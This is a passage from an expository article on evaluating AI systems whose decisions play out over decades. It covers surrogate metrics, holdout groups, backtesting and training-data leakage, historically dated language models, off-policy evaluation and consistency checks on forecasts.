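Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement that nobody can validate a surrogate index without running some long experiments. Large platforms run tens of thousands of experiments a year, most lasting between three days and three months. Even a few long experiments would show how well an index predicts long-term results, but only for changes similar to the ones tested. An index that works for notifications may be badly misleading for a change in how the app ranks posts.

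Statistical tests on short experiments are a poor substitute for long-term results because an error can be large enough to do damage but too small to detect. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) shows this with data from a retailer's email campaign that reached 64,000 customers. Chen hid most of the purchases and tried to estimate the campaign's effect from early signals such as website visits. The resulting estimate, called a surrogate index, was off by about 25%, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 7% of the time. A test designed to detect such failures did so in only 11% of attempts. The test did detect the problem on a dataset of 14 million users, but few organizations have that much data.

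Chen recommends using any long-term outcomes that have already arrived to correct the index. Suppose an experiment's earliest customers show an actual effect of 1.0 point, and the index predicts 1.8 for the same people and 2.0 for everyone. The corrected estimate adds the predicted difference between the groups to the measured effect, which gives 1.0 + (2.0 − 1.8) = 1.2. The full method shrinks this adjustment when the index predicts poorly. The correction works if the early customers are like a random sample of all customers, but it fails if the treatment's effect changes during the experiment.

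A company with many completed experiments can use them to learn how early effects relate to late ones, which avoids some of the bias in observational data. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, did this with 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. They predicted a new experiment's effect on day 55 from its first 20 days, using past experiments whose early effects had followed a similar path. This method beat simplified versions of the surrogate index. They also found that treatment effects changed over time differently from the outcomes themselves, which is evidence that surrogacy and comparability don't both hold at DoorDash.

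Chance differences between groups can distort what companies learn from past experiments. If the treated group happens to include more enthusiastic users, its early and late results will both look better, even if the treatment did nothing. Across hundreds of experiments with tiny true effects, these chance differences make early effects seem to predict late ones. The correlation remains even when researchers shuffle the records of who was treated, which removes any real effects. One remedy is to split each experiment's users in half at random and compare the early effect in one half with the late effect in the other, since the two halves don't share the same chance differences. Companies also need at least as many long experiments as there are measures in the index, and Sigerson and colleagues say that many companies have too few.

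### Keeping a long-run holdout

A holdout is a randomly chosen group that an organization keeps off a new system to compare long-term outcomes. Facebook's two-year test worked this way, except that it removed the quality rules for the chosen group instead of withholding something new. A holdout requires no surrogate, no observational sample and no assumption about how early results relate to late ones.

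Suppose a lender lets a new AI system decide 90% of applications and sends the other 10%, chosen at random, to its old system. If 5% of the old system's loans default and 6% of the new system's do, the lender needs about 4,200 loans from the old system and 38,000 from the new one for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To detect a difference of half a percentage point, it would need about four times as many loans from each.

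A recession distorts the comparison much less than it distorts a check of one system's predictions, because it raises defaults in both groups and most of its effect cancels. Less of it would cancel if the new system had chosen borrowers who were more exposed to a recession.

Holdouts are expensive to maintain, and if the new system is better, the people in the holdout get worse decisions for years. If the lender keeps replacing its model, the result shows whether the series of models did better than the old system, but not whether the latest model does.

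Some decisions don't allow a holdout group. An employer can give savings advice to only half its workers, but a pension fund can't use two return assumptions at once to set contributions for the same promises. Even if a regulator randomly assigned assumptions to different funds, comparing the results would take decades.

### From two months to fifty years

Platforms measure long-term outcomes over periods that are very short by a pension fund's standards: 63 days at Netflix, 55 days at DoorDash and two years at Facebook. Even the California trial lasted only nine years, less than a fifth of the time a fund takes to pay the benefits it promises a young worker.

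In an analysis for the research organization Rethink Priorities, Bernard, who worked on the test of nine development trials, used eight of them to estimate how fast the index's errors grow. He measured effects in standard deviations, corrected the predictions for their average bias, and compared short-range and long-range predictions of the same outcome. The squared error grew by about 0.0009 for each additional year between the early measures and the outcome. The 95% range ran from −0.0013 to 0.0031, so the data are consistent with no growth. Six of the eight trials lasted nine years or less, and only one, on deworming in Kenya, lasted 20 years.

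He then calculated how much weight a prediction deserves if the alternative is to assume no effect. The actual long-term effects in these trials had a variance of 0.054, so the weight on a prediction *t* years ahead is

0.054 / (0.054 + 0.0009 × t)

For a 50-year prediction, the weight is about 55%, so a predicted gain of 1.0 becomes a best guess of 0.55. At the top of the 95% range for error growth, the weight is 26%. These figures are rough because they extend a straight line well past the data and assume that the causes of error over 20 years will add error at the same rate over 50.

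A surrogate index for outcomes half a century away also requires researchers to have followed an observational sample for nearly that long. For example, a fund might want to know how an AI system's health advice to its members will affect their survival to 90. Blood pressure and smoking at 62 would be natural surrogates. But today's 90-year-olds were 62 in 1998, and the link between blood pressure and death in their generation depends on the treatments they have received since then. The fund would have to assume that the same link will hold for members who turn 90 in 2054.

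## Can a system be tested on decisions from the past?

An evaluator can avoid a 30-year wait by running a backtest, which means giving the system only what people knew on some past date, asking for its forecasts or decisions, and scoring them against what happened next. In a test that might take an afternoon, the hypothetical pension fund could hand over its records, mortality tables and market data up to the end of 1996, ask for death rates through 2026, and compare the answers with the deaths it recorded.

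A test on past decisions, or backtest, is fair only with a strict time split, which means that nothing from after the chosen date reaches the system. Deleting the later rows of a spreadsheet isn't enough, because organizations revise old figures. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the energy company Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer show the original numbers, so a backtest set in 1999 could use earnings that no investor had seen at the time.

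The split applies to outcomes too. A lender that backtests a model as of January 2020 can train it on the final results of three-year loans made by January 2017. For newer loans, it can use only the payments that had arrived by January 2020. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in finance, recommends repeating such tests at a series of dates, leaving a gap between the training and test periods, and checking results under different market conditions.

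### Three 30-year periods in a century

A century of data holds only three separate 30-year periods. An evaluator can get 71 periods from the years 1926 to 2025 by letting them overlap (1926–1955, 1927–1956 and so on), but each shares 29 of its 30 years with the next. If annual returns are independent, the average of all 71 is only about as precise as the average of 2.8 separate periods. It is slightly less precise than the average of three because overlapping weights the years unevenly, counting those in the middle of the century 30 times each but 1926 and 2025 only once.

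Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2018), in *Long-Horizon Predictability*, found that overlapping periods add little to studies of long-run stock returns, and that the usual statistical adjustments for overlap greatly overstated the evidence that stock valuations predict those returns. They conclude that there is much less evidence than published research implies.

Three results can't establish much. A system that passes a test in all three periods might have a true pass rate of only 37%, since a system with that rate would pass all three about 5% of the time. When tested on return assumptions, even a system that knew the true average return exactly would usually miss the actual 30-year average by more than one point. With the 12-point yearly volatility assumed earlier, the two averages typically differ by about 2.2 points, so the system would come within one point in only 35% of periods,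 and in all three periods only about 4% of the time.

Shorter forecasts can be tested more times on the same historical record. A century of death rates can test ten separate ten-year forecasts, but the first few cover years before antibiotics were in use, and none of the ten tests a 30-year forecast.

### Picking the winner of many backtests

Developers usually test several versions of a system, adjusting the data, prompts and settings and keeping whichever version scores best. With only one history to test on, some version will usually score well by luck. Suppose a developer tests 100 versions over three periods. The versions only guess at future returns, and each guess has a one in four chance of landing within a point of the actual figure. On average, one version in 64 will be right in all three periods, so there is a 79% chance that at least one of the 100 will have a perfect record.

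Short-horizon tests have the same problem. Investors often judge a trading strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average yearly return above that of a safe investment divided by its volatility. Over *y* years, a worthless strategy's measured ratio has a standard error of about 1/√y. The best of 100 worthless strategies will be 2.5 standard errors above zero on average, so after five years it will have a ratio of about 1.1, which looks very good.

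*Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) describes Bailey and colleagues' proposal to control this risk by setting a minimum length for backtests. By the arithmetic above, keeping the luckiest strategy's expected ratio below 1 requires about 6.3 years of data for 100 independent trials and 10.5 years for 1,000.

Bailey and colleagues also proposed a way to estimate the probability of backtest overfitting, which is how often the strategy that did best in one half of the history does no better than the median strategy in the other half. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) applies it to trading strategies discovered by language models. The method cuts the history into 16 blocks and goes through all 12,870 ways of choosing eight of them. Each time, it finds the strategy that did best in the chosen blocks and checks its rank in the other eight. With a century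 of data, each block covers about six years, so the method can't handle outcomes that take 30.

*Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) describes White's Reality Check, an older test of whether the best strategy's lead is larger than luck would produce among all the strategies examined. The paper also warns that a strategy that passes every such test can still give materially different results in different backtesting software.

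All these methods need a full count of what people tried. An AI system that tests thousands of strategies overnight can log every one. But developers also skip some ideas without testing them because they already know how history turned out, and those are much harder to count. Anyone designing a mortality model in 2026 knows that improvement slowed around 2011, and may choose a design that would have predicted the slowdown without realizing that this knowledge makes the design seem sensible.

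Luck can also decide a ranking when many questions depend on one event. Suppose a test set from early 2024 contains 100 questions about 2025, and every answer will be yes if one candidate wins the US presidential election and no if the other does. A forecaster who gives 50% each time gets a Brier score (the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome) of 0.25. One who assumes a winner gets either a perfect 0 or the worst possible score, 1. The second forecaster does worse on average but has an even chance of finishing first. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who said he had structured his answers to maximize his chance of winning. They recommend several separate test periods, each with its own starting date, so that one lucky guess counts in only one of them.

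### When the system has already read the answers

Internet text up to 2026 covers the 2008 crash, the pandemic, and probably many of the past century's death rates. A language model trained on that text and asked to forecast 2016 as if it were 1996 may recall the outcome instead of predicting it. This can happen even if the test question isn't in the training data, because any later text that reflects the outcome can give it away.

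A forecaster can sometimes deduce the answer to a question from the fact that the evaluator already knows it. For example, someone could have asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster who knows that the test is being run in 2025 can deduce that she did not, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and the evaluator already has an answer. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be answered without forecasting for reasons like this.

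Questions written afterward from news reports are worse, because newspapers seldom report that something didn't happen. On one such dataset, even weak classifiers reached more than 80% accuracy by using shortcuts. Paleka and colleagues judged that over 90% of its questions were too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, such as whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

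Search engines also reveal information about later events, even if every page has the right date, because they rank old pages by what later turned out to matter. When the researchers searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020, they got prominent results about US politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 favored results about the city's Institute of Virology.

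A model's training data may also include events after its stated cutoff, the date when the data supposedly end. When asked about meetings between Presidents Biden and Xi in 2023, a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October that year answered that it knew of none. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November 15. This might have been a good guess, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. Paleka and colleagues show that leakage could have raised published scores, which makes high scores hard to trust, but they don't prove that it raised any.

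### Why the obvious remedies fail

Telling a model to ignore what it knows about past events doesn't work. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions and told them to ignore what they knew about the questions that predated their training cutoffs. Their forecasts still reflected the leaked knowledge, even when their written reasoning appeared to follow the instruction. Asking a model what it knows is also unreliable. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5 denied knowing an outcome and then produced the correct value.

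Controlling what a model can look up is easier than controlling what it learned in training. *Hindcast* (2026) replays old prediction markets and lets models search only an archive of Reddit posts, stored in monthly snapshots that never change. The questions still have to come from after the model's training cutoff, because otherwise it may already have learned the answers.

Many evaluators check for leakage by comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, ran a version of this check on five leading models. They used only questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorized the answers, but four of the five did significantly better on the older questions. Models legitimately know more about events close to their cutoff, and Zhang and Stadie prove that evaluators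 can't distinguish this from leakage by scores alone, however many questions they use.

Even a little leakage can make a system look much more accurate than it is. Suppose an event happened, and a forecast made without any memory of the outcome would have put its chance at 40%, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a partial memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09. In general, moving a forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth removes a fraction *w*(2 − *w*) of the error, so moving it halfway removes three-quarters.

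Zhang and Stadie offer two ways to measure leakage. The first is to look for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, since without leakage a model's knowledge should fade gradually. The second is to compare the model with one whose earlier cutoff rules out training on the answers. Using these methods on leading models, they found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff and no significant leakage in five other models that had looked suspicious. But a jump at a 2026 cutoff is little evidence of what the model has memorized from 2006. For a 30-year backtest, the second method needs a model trained on nothing written after 1996.

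### Models that stop at a fixed date

Researchers have begun to train such models from scratch on old text. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, introduced ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, which now have a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) adds instruction-following versions and notes that the 1999 model leaves more than two decades for testing. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024.

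Other models have much earlier training cutoffs. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on English text from before 1931. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compare their own model, TypewriterLM, with talkie and several others. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models that stop before 1918.

The table shows some of Luo and colleagues' results. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. A model that guessed at random would score about 25% on either.

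| Model | Training text ends | Size (billion parameters) | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 | 30% | 26% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 37% | 32% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43% | 36% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 56% | 50% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 | 51% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77% | 66% |

The best historical model performs about as well as GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. Part of the gap comes from the tests' modern language. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a set of HellaSwag questions in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose by about 4 points and Qwen3-4B's fell by 12. But talkie correctly explained and dated only 34.5% of the tested events from before its cutoff, and the best version of TypewriterLM only 6.2%. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that historical models were the best at judging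 which answers fit a period but couldn't compete with commercial models at writing their own.

The models with recent cutoffs are weak too. On MMLU, a four-option test of academic knowledge, DatedGPT's 2024 model scored 23.7%, no better than guessing. The DatedGPT models still had some practical use when Yan and colleagues had them classify news headlines as good or bad for a company's stock and traded on the answers. The Sharpe ratio was 3.20 when each model had been trained on nothing from the year it was judging, and 3.65 when the 2024 model judged every year. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Malamud and colleagues, 2026) also reports that portfolios built with date-limited models did nearly as well as those built with models trained on later data. Leakage may therefore matter little when predicting the next day's price from a headline, but a model that had memorized the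 century's returns would have a large advantage in predicting a 30-year average.

Language models trained on historical text can still learn about later events. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM knew about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, because library catalogs often date a journal by its first issue and the filter had let later volumes through. Talkie knows some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, according to *Introducing talkie*. Its developers also used modern Claude models to judge its answers and hold practice conversations with it, which could introduce modern knowledge. TypewriterLM's developers avoided this problem by building its practice answers almost entirely from words in pre-1913 documents.

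These models make a decades-long backtest possible, but it tests the historical model rather than the system a fund would use. If talkie forecast the 1950s poorly, that might be because it is a weak model, and a 2026 system might do much better. If it forecast them well, the fund would still have to assume that the newer system shares whatever made talkie succeed. Using a historical model as Zhang and Stadie's clean comparison doesn't solve this, because they warn that a comparison model that is too weak makes leakage look larger than it is.

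Bigger models will help. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level model that summer, and estimated that they could collect enough old text to train one similar to the original ChatGPT. That model would still be about four years behind today's systems. Tests of it would also be limited by the same shortage of history, because only three separate 30-year periods fit between 1931 and 2026.

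The fund can avoid much of this problem if it can test the parts of its system separately. If a statistical formula projects the death rates and the language model only gathers data and writes the report, the fund can refit the formula to data from before 1996 and test it without any leakage from the language model.

### Testing decisions instead of forecasts

Decisions about loans and contributions are harder to backtest than mortality forecasts, because the records show only the results of what people chose. Off-policy evaluation tries to use records of decisions made under one rule to estimate how a different rule would have performed.

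It works by giving more weight to records that resemble what the new rule would do. Suppose a lender's old rule approved a random 20% of borderline applicants, and a new rule would approve them all. Each approved applicant stands in for five, so the lender counts each result five times. For a series of *H* decisions, the weights multiply. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives the standard importance-sampling estimate, which in simpler notation is

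estimated value = (1/n) Σ ρ × (total result of the record)

ρ = [π(a₁|s₁) / μ(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_H|s_H) / μ(a_H|s_H)]

Here *n* is the number of records, and *s* and *a* are the situation and the action at each step. The new rule would choose that action with probability π, and the old rule chose it with probability μ.

Suppose 10,000 funds had each tossed a coin every year to choose between a high and a low contribution, so that both choices occur equally often in every situation. The trustees want to know how a fixed rule would have done, such as paying the high amount whenever assets are below target. Each year, a fund's choice matches the rule half the time. A match doubles the weight of that fund's record (1 / 0.5 = 2), and a single mismatch reduces it to zero.

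| Decisions in a row | Share of records that match throughout | Chance that 10,000 records include a match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | almost 100% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 99.99% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1% |
| 30 | 1 in 1.07 billion | 0.001% |

With 20 yearly decisions, the estimate will be zero about 99% of the time, because no fund followed the rule throughout. In the remaining 1%, the method counts one fund as if it were more than a million funds, and the estimate is about 105 times that fund's actual result. The average estimate over every dataset that might have occurred is exactly right, but the trustees have only one dataset.

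*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) discusses this case and notes that the problem can be even worse when the past decisions involved no randomness. Real funds don't choose at random. If every fund below its target had raised contributions, no record would show what happens when such a fund doesn't raise them, and the formula would divide by zero.

Researchers call this growth in variance the curse of horizon, and it also affects less extreme comparisons. In an example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the variance of the weights is 2.8 after four decisions, 256 after 16 and 5.8 billion after 64. When the variances are estimated from 100,000 simulated records, the estimate for 64 decisions is lower than the one for 32, even though the true variance keeps growing. This happens because records with enormous weights are so rare that none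 appear in the sample. Data this inadequate could therefore give an evaluator a misleadingly small margin of error. In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026), the numbers in the calculations often grew too large for the computer to store.

Often nobody has recorded the old rule's probabilities, but evaluators can estimate them from past decisions. With enough data, this even reduces the variance, but in small samples it adds a bias that grows exponentially with the number of decisions, according to *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2025).

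### Ways around the curse

A doubly robust estimator starts with a model's predictions of the results and uses the weighted records only to correct its mistakes. For one decision, it averages

q̂(s, π) + ρ × (r − q̂(s, a))

The first term is the predicted result under the new rule. The second is the actual result *r* minus the prediction for the action taken, multiplied by the weight. Suppose the lender's model predicts a profit of $100 on each of 100 borderline applicants, but the 20 whom the old rule approved brought in $80 each. The prediction errors for those 20, −$20 each and counted five times, lower the average by $20, so the estimate is $80. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the predictions or the weights are right.

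Over many decisions, the corrections still contain the multiplied weights. These weights do little harm if the predictions are almost perfect, but an evaluator who could be sure of that would have little need for the records. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) notes that the variance of even doubly robust methods generally grows exponentially with the horizon, unless the records show everything about the current situation that affects the future.

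When the records do show all of that, there is a much better approach. If only a fund's present situation matters, the evaluator can ignore how it got there. Instead of looking for funds that matched the rule for 20 years running, the evaluator can use every fund whose choice matched this year, which is about half of them. The weight becomes

[share of funds in this situation under the new rule / share under the old rule] × [π(a|s) / μ(a|s)]

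The first ratio is hard to estimate because nobody has seen the new rule in operation, but using it avoids the long product. Stationary-distribution estimators use one set of ratios for every year. They assume that the process has become steady, meaning that each situation occurs about as often from one year to the next and leads to the same results. If so, one long record can be used in place of many.

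Testing on past decisions might suit a recommender system that serves similar people every day. For a pension fund, a description of the situation would have to include members' health, the employer's finances and the state of medicine, and a fund's situation in 2026 will not recur. If weaker employers tended to choose low contributions and the records left out their finances, the test would lead to wrongly attributing those employers' later troubles to the contributions.

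*What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* belongs to a recent line of work on the easier question of how a rule very close to the present one would do. In the coin-toss example, suppose the new rule chose the high contribution 55% of the time instead of 50%. The variance of the weights after 20 decisions would be only 0.22, compared with about a million for the fixed rule. The trustees would get a usable estimate of the effect of this small change, but to learn about the fixed rule, they would have to assume that effects grow in proportion to the size of the change.

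### Failing and passing a backtest

Backtests are better for identifying bad systems than for certifying good ones. If a system given 1996 data predicts death rates for 2016 that are far too high, and simply extending the recent trend does much better, the fund has good reason to reject the system. Overconfidence is also fairly easy to catch. If a system's 90% ranges are right, there is about a 1% chance that six or fewer of ten independent outcomes will fall inside them.

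Even a backtest with leakage can expose a bad system, because leaked answers usually help. If a language model may have read the last 30 years of mortality data and still forecasts them badly, it would probably do no better on the next 30. Evaluators should first check that the model wasn't overcorrecting after being told to ignore what it knew. The test is worth running even before anyone has a model trained only on data from before the test period, as long as nobody cites a pass as evidence that the system forecasts well.

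Even a clean test shows only how a system performs under the conditions tested. The model with the best record on UK mortality in 2011 would probably have missed the slowdown. Testing across several periods helps if they include different kinds of change, and simulated futures can add conditions that have never occurred. But if turning points come at random about once every 40 years, a 30-year forecast has a 53% chance of including at least one, and a backtest on a period without any can't show how the system would perform when one comes.

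## What can be checked before any outcome arrives?

There are few past outcomes against which to backtest a 30-year assumption. But the trustees of the hypothetical fund can start checking the AI system the same day it delivers its recommendation. They can look for contradictions in its answers, check how well it forecasts events a few months away, run it in a simulated economy, or have an actuary review its reasoning. Each of these checks can expose a bad system, but a system that passes all of them can still be wrong about 2054.

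### Looking for contradictions

Suppose the system assumes a 7% return when it sets contributions. When asked separately, it forecasts 2.5% inflation and a 3.5% return after inflation. Together those forecasts imply a return of 1.025 × 1.035 − 1, or about 6.1%, almost a full point below the assumed 7%. This inconsistency takes a minute to find, while investment returns would take centuries to reveal an error of that size. At least one of the three figures must be wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

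*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turns this idea into a general test for models whose answers nobody can grade. The tester picks questions whose true answers must obey some rule, asks the model each question separately, and checks whether its answers obey the rule. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. The test can prove from a single violation that the model is wrong somewhere, but it can't prove that the model is right, however many checks it passes.

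Researchers put 380 forecasting questions, with 1,220 variants, to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The chance that an event happens and the chance that it doesn't should add up to 100%. GPT-3.5's answers missed this by more than 20 percentage points on 52.6% of the questions, and GPT-4's on 10.9%. When the researchers reworded a question, GPT-4's forecasts differed by more than 20 points in 12.5% of cases. Randomness explained less than a fifth of these large differences. Both models did worst on Bayes' rule, which links the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A. GPT-4 broke it badly in 58.8% of cases, and GPT-3.5 in 68.6%.

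These models are old, and newer ones probably contradict themselves less. But the small improvement on Bayes' rule suggests that complicated checks may stay useful after models pass the easy ones.

A pension fund could check a model's forecasts for consistency in many ways. The forecast chance of surviving from 62 to 90 has to equal the chance of surviving from 62 to 80 times the chance of surviving from 80 to 90. If the model forecasts that death rates will fall by 1% a year, it has to forecast a fall of about 18% over 20 years. Asking about expected investment returns in different wordings would also show how much trustees could raise the return assumption by choosing the wording that gives the highest answer.

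The method also works for decisions. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects, then changed their criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. A lender could run the same test on loan applications by adding to an applicant's debts, which should never turn a rejection into an approval.

A system can fail a check and still be good overall. Leela Chess Zero plays chess far better than any human, but Fluri and colleagues found positions where rotating or mirroring the board, which can't affect who wins, changed its estimate of the winning chances by up to 69%. Such failures were rare, but the researchers found up to nine times as many large ones when they used a search algorithm instead of picking positions at random. An evaluator who tries only a few dozen random questions on a strong system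 will probably miss most of its contradictions.

### How far consistency tracks accuracy

A contradiction is a definite error, but the trustees mainly want to know whether a more consistent system is also a more accurate one. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, using questions that resolved in the summer of 2024. They measured inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model. If a model gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite, someone who sells it a $1 bet on each at those prices collects $1.10 and pays out only $1. (The actual measure uses a more complicated betting market, but a check counts as failed at about this level.)

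The table shows how closely inconsistency on some of the ten checks tracked forecasting error, measured by the Brier score. A correlation of 1 would mean that the check ranked the forecasters by accuracy almost perfectly, and 0 would mean that it did not help to rank them.

| Check | Questions from prediction sites | Questions from news articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of A × chance of B given A = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
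| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording makes no difference | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| The chance of "A or B" is within its logical limits | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check did best. In the pension example, if the system gives a 40% chance of a major new dementia drug by 2040, and a 50% chance that death rates will fall by more than 2% a year if one arrives, it has to give a 20% chance of both happening. The simplest checks, on opposites and rewording, were nearly useless on the news questions.

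Part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues compared their models' Brier scores with their error rates on an academic knowledge test, which involves no forecasting, and found correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. The combined consistency score correlated only slightly more strongly with Brier scores, though their other measure of inconsistency had a larger lead, at 0.85 and 0.66. They also warn that they tested too few forecasters to be sure the pattern will hold for future models. All of these questions resolved within months, so the correlations are weak evidence about 30-year forecasts. The researchers have written 3,000 more checks on questions that run to 2028.

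Making a model more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers to make them consistent. The forecaster did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks, and its forecasts didn't reliably improve. Fluri and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Large violations on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, while those on rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. If a developer trains a system to pass the fund's checks, passing them will mean much less, so the fund should keep some of them private.

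A system can easily pass consistency checks and still be wrong. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the checks on opposites and rewording. Suppose the fund's system assumes that death rates will fall by 1% a year when they will actually fall by 2%. If it applies the 1% correctly at every age and in every year, no consistency check will detect the error. The British forecasters who wrongly expected improvement to fade also had a coherent view.

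A forecast can also affect its own outcome, as when a shortfall warning leads trustees to raise contributions. Several different forecasts could then each come true if people acted on them, as Fluri and colleagues note, but their checks don't allow for this.

### Records on short-range questions

AI systems now forecast near-term events about as well as professionals. The forecasting site Metaculus runs regular contests between bots and professional forecasters, who are people with strong track records. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

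The tie does not establish that the bots are as good as the professionals. The reported p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the true gap could be 6 points in either direction. Professionals also took the top four places in the individual ranking. The result depended heavily on which bots were chosen, since a team of all 274 scored 12 points below the professionals.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from a different contest. (Superforecasters are people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments.) Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and facing new questions. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters'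 predictions, but the objection is reasonable. It doesn't apply to the Metaculus contest, where the professionals and bots competed at the same time.

Questions in these contests resolve quickly. In the spring round, according to Metaculus, bots forecast 297 scored questions about events between January and May 2026. The fund needs to know whether forecasting skill over four months predicts skill over forty years.

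Accuracy on short forecasts may not carry over to long ones, because the two can depend on different things. The trend error described earlier makes the system's forecast of death rates wrong by only 1% after a year but by about 36% after 30. A contest to predict next year's deaths would mostly reward knowing the current level, so a forecaster could win without knowing the trend.

### From five years to twenty-five

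Very few forecasts are old enough to test this directly. Many past long-range forecasts are too vague to score, according to Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), and sometimes the agency that measured the outcome has stopped measuring it reliably. A fund that records an AI system's predictions should therefore define them in terms of its own records where it can.

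*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) draws on some of the few usable long-range forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and other well-educated forecasters which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. By 2022 all the outcomes were known, so the forecasts could be scored using Brier scores, where lower is better.

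| | New nuclear powers | Changed borders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases that changed within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Specialists' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Added error for each extra year ahead | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation were better than other forecasters. They also beat a formula that always gave the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. They had a small lead on the five-year questions and a lead over all three periods together. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage, and errors about borders grew two and a half times as fast. An evaluator who had seen only the nuclear results would have been too optimistic about borders.

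The evidence is thin. The study had 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country, and the nuclear results depend on what happened in India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. The study also compares groups, so it doesn't show that the individuals with the best five-year records had the best 25-year records.

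The forecasters often failed a consistency check. If a country has a 10% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons in each five-year period, and the periods are independent, the chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most forecasters whose five-year estimate was 10% or higher gave long-range estimates that were too low by this rule. The proliferation specialists came closest to following the rule and were also the most accurate, though that could be a coincidence in such a small group.

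Forecasters who are more accurate over short periods may still agree with the others about the distant future. In 1997, nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 5% to nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. No one used any, so the specialists scored better. But the two groups' forecasts over 100 years were 40% and 42%, so knowing which group did better in the first decade would barely change an estimate for the century.

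A larger study tested whether accurate forecasters view long-term risks differently. In 2022, a tournament collected predictions from 169 experts and superforecasters on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyzes the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that resolved first. Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100.

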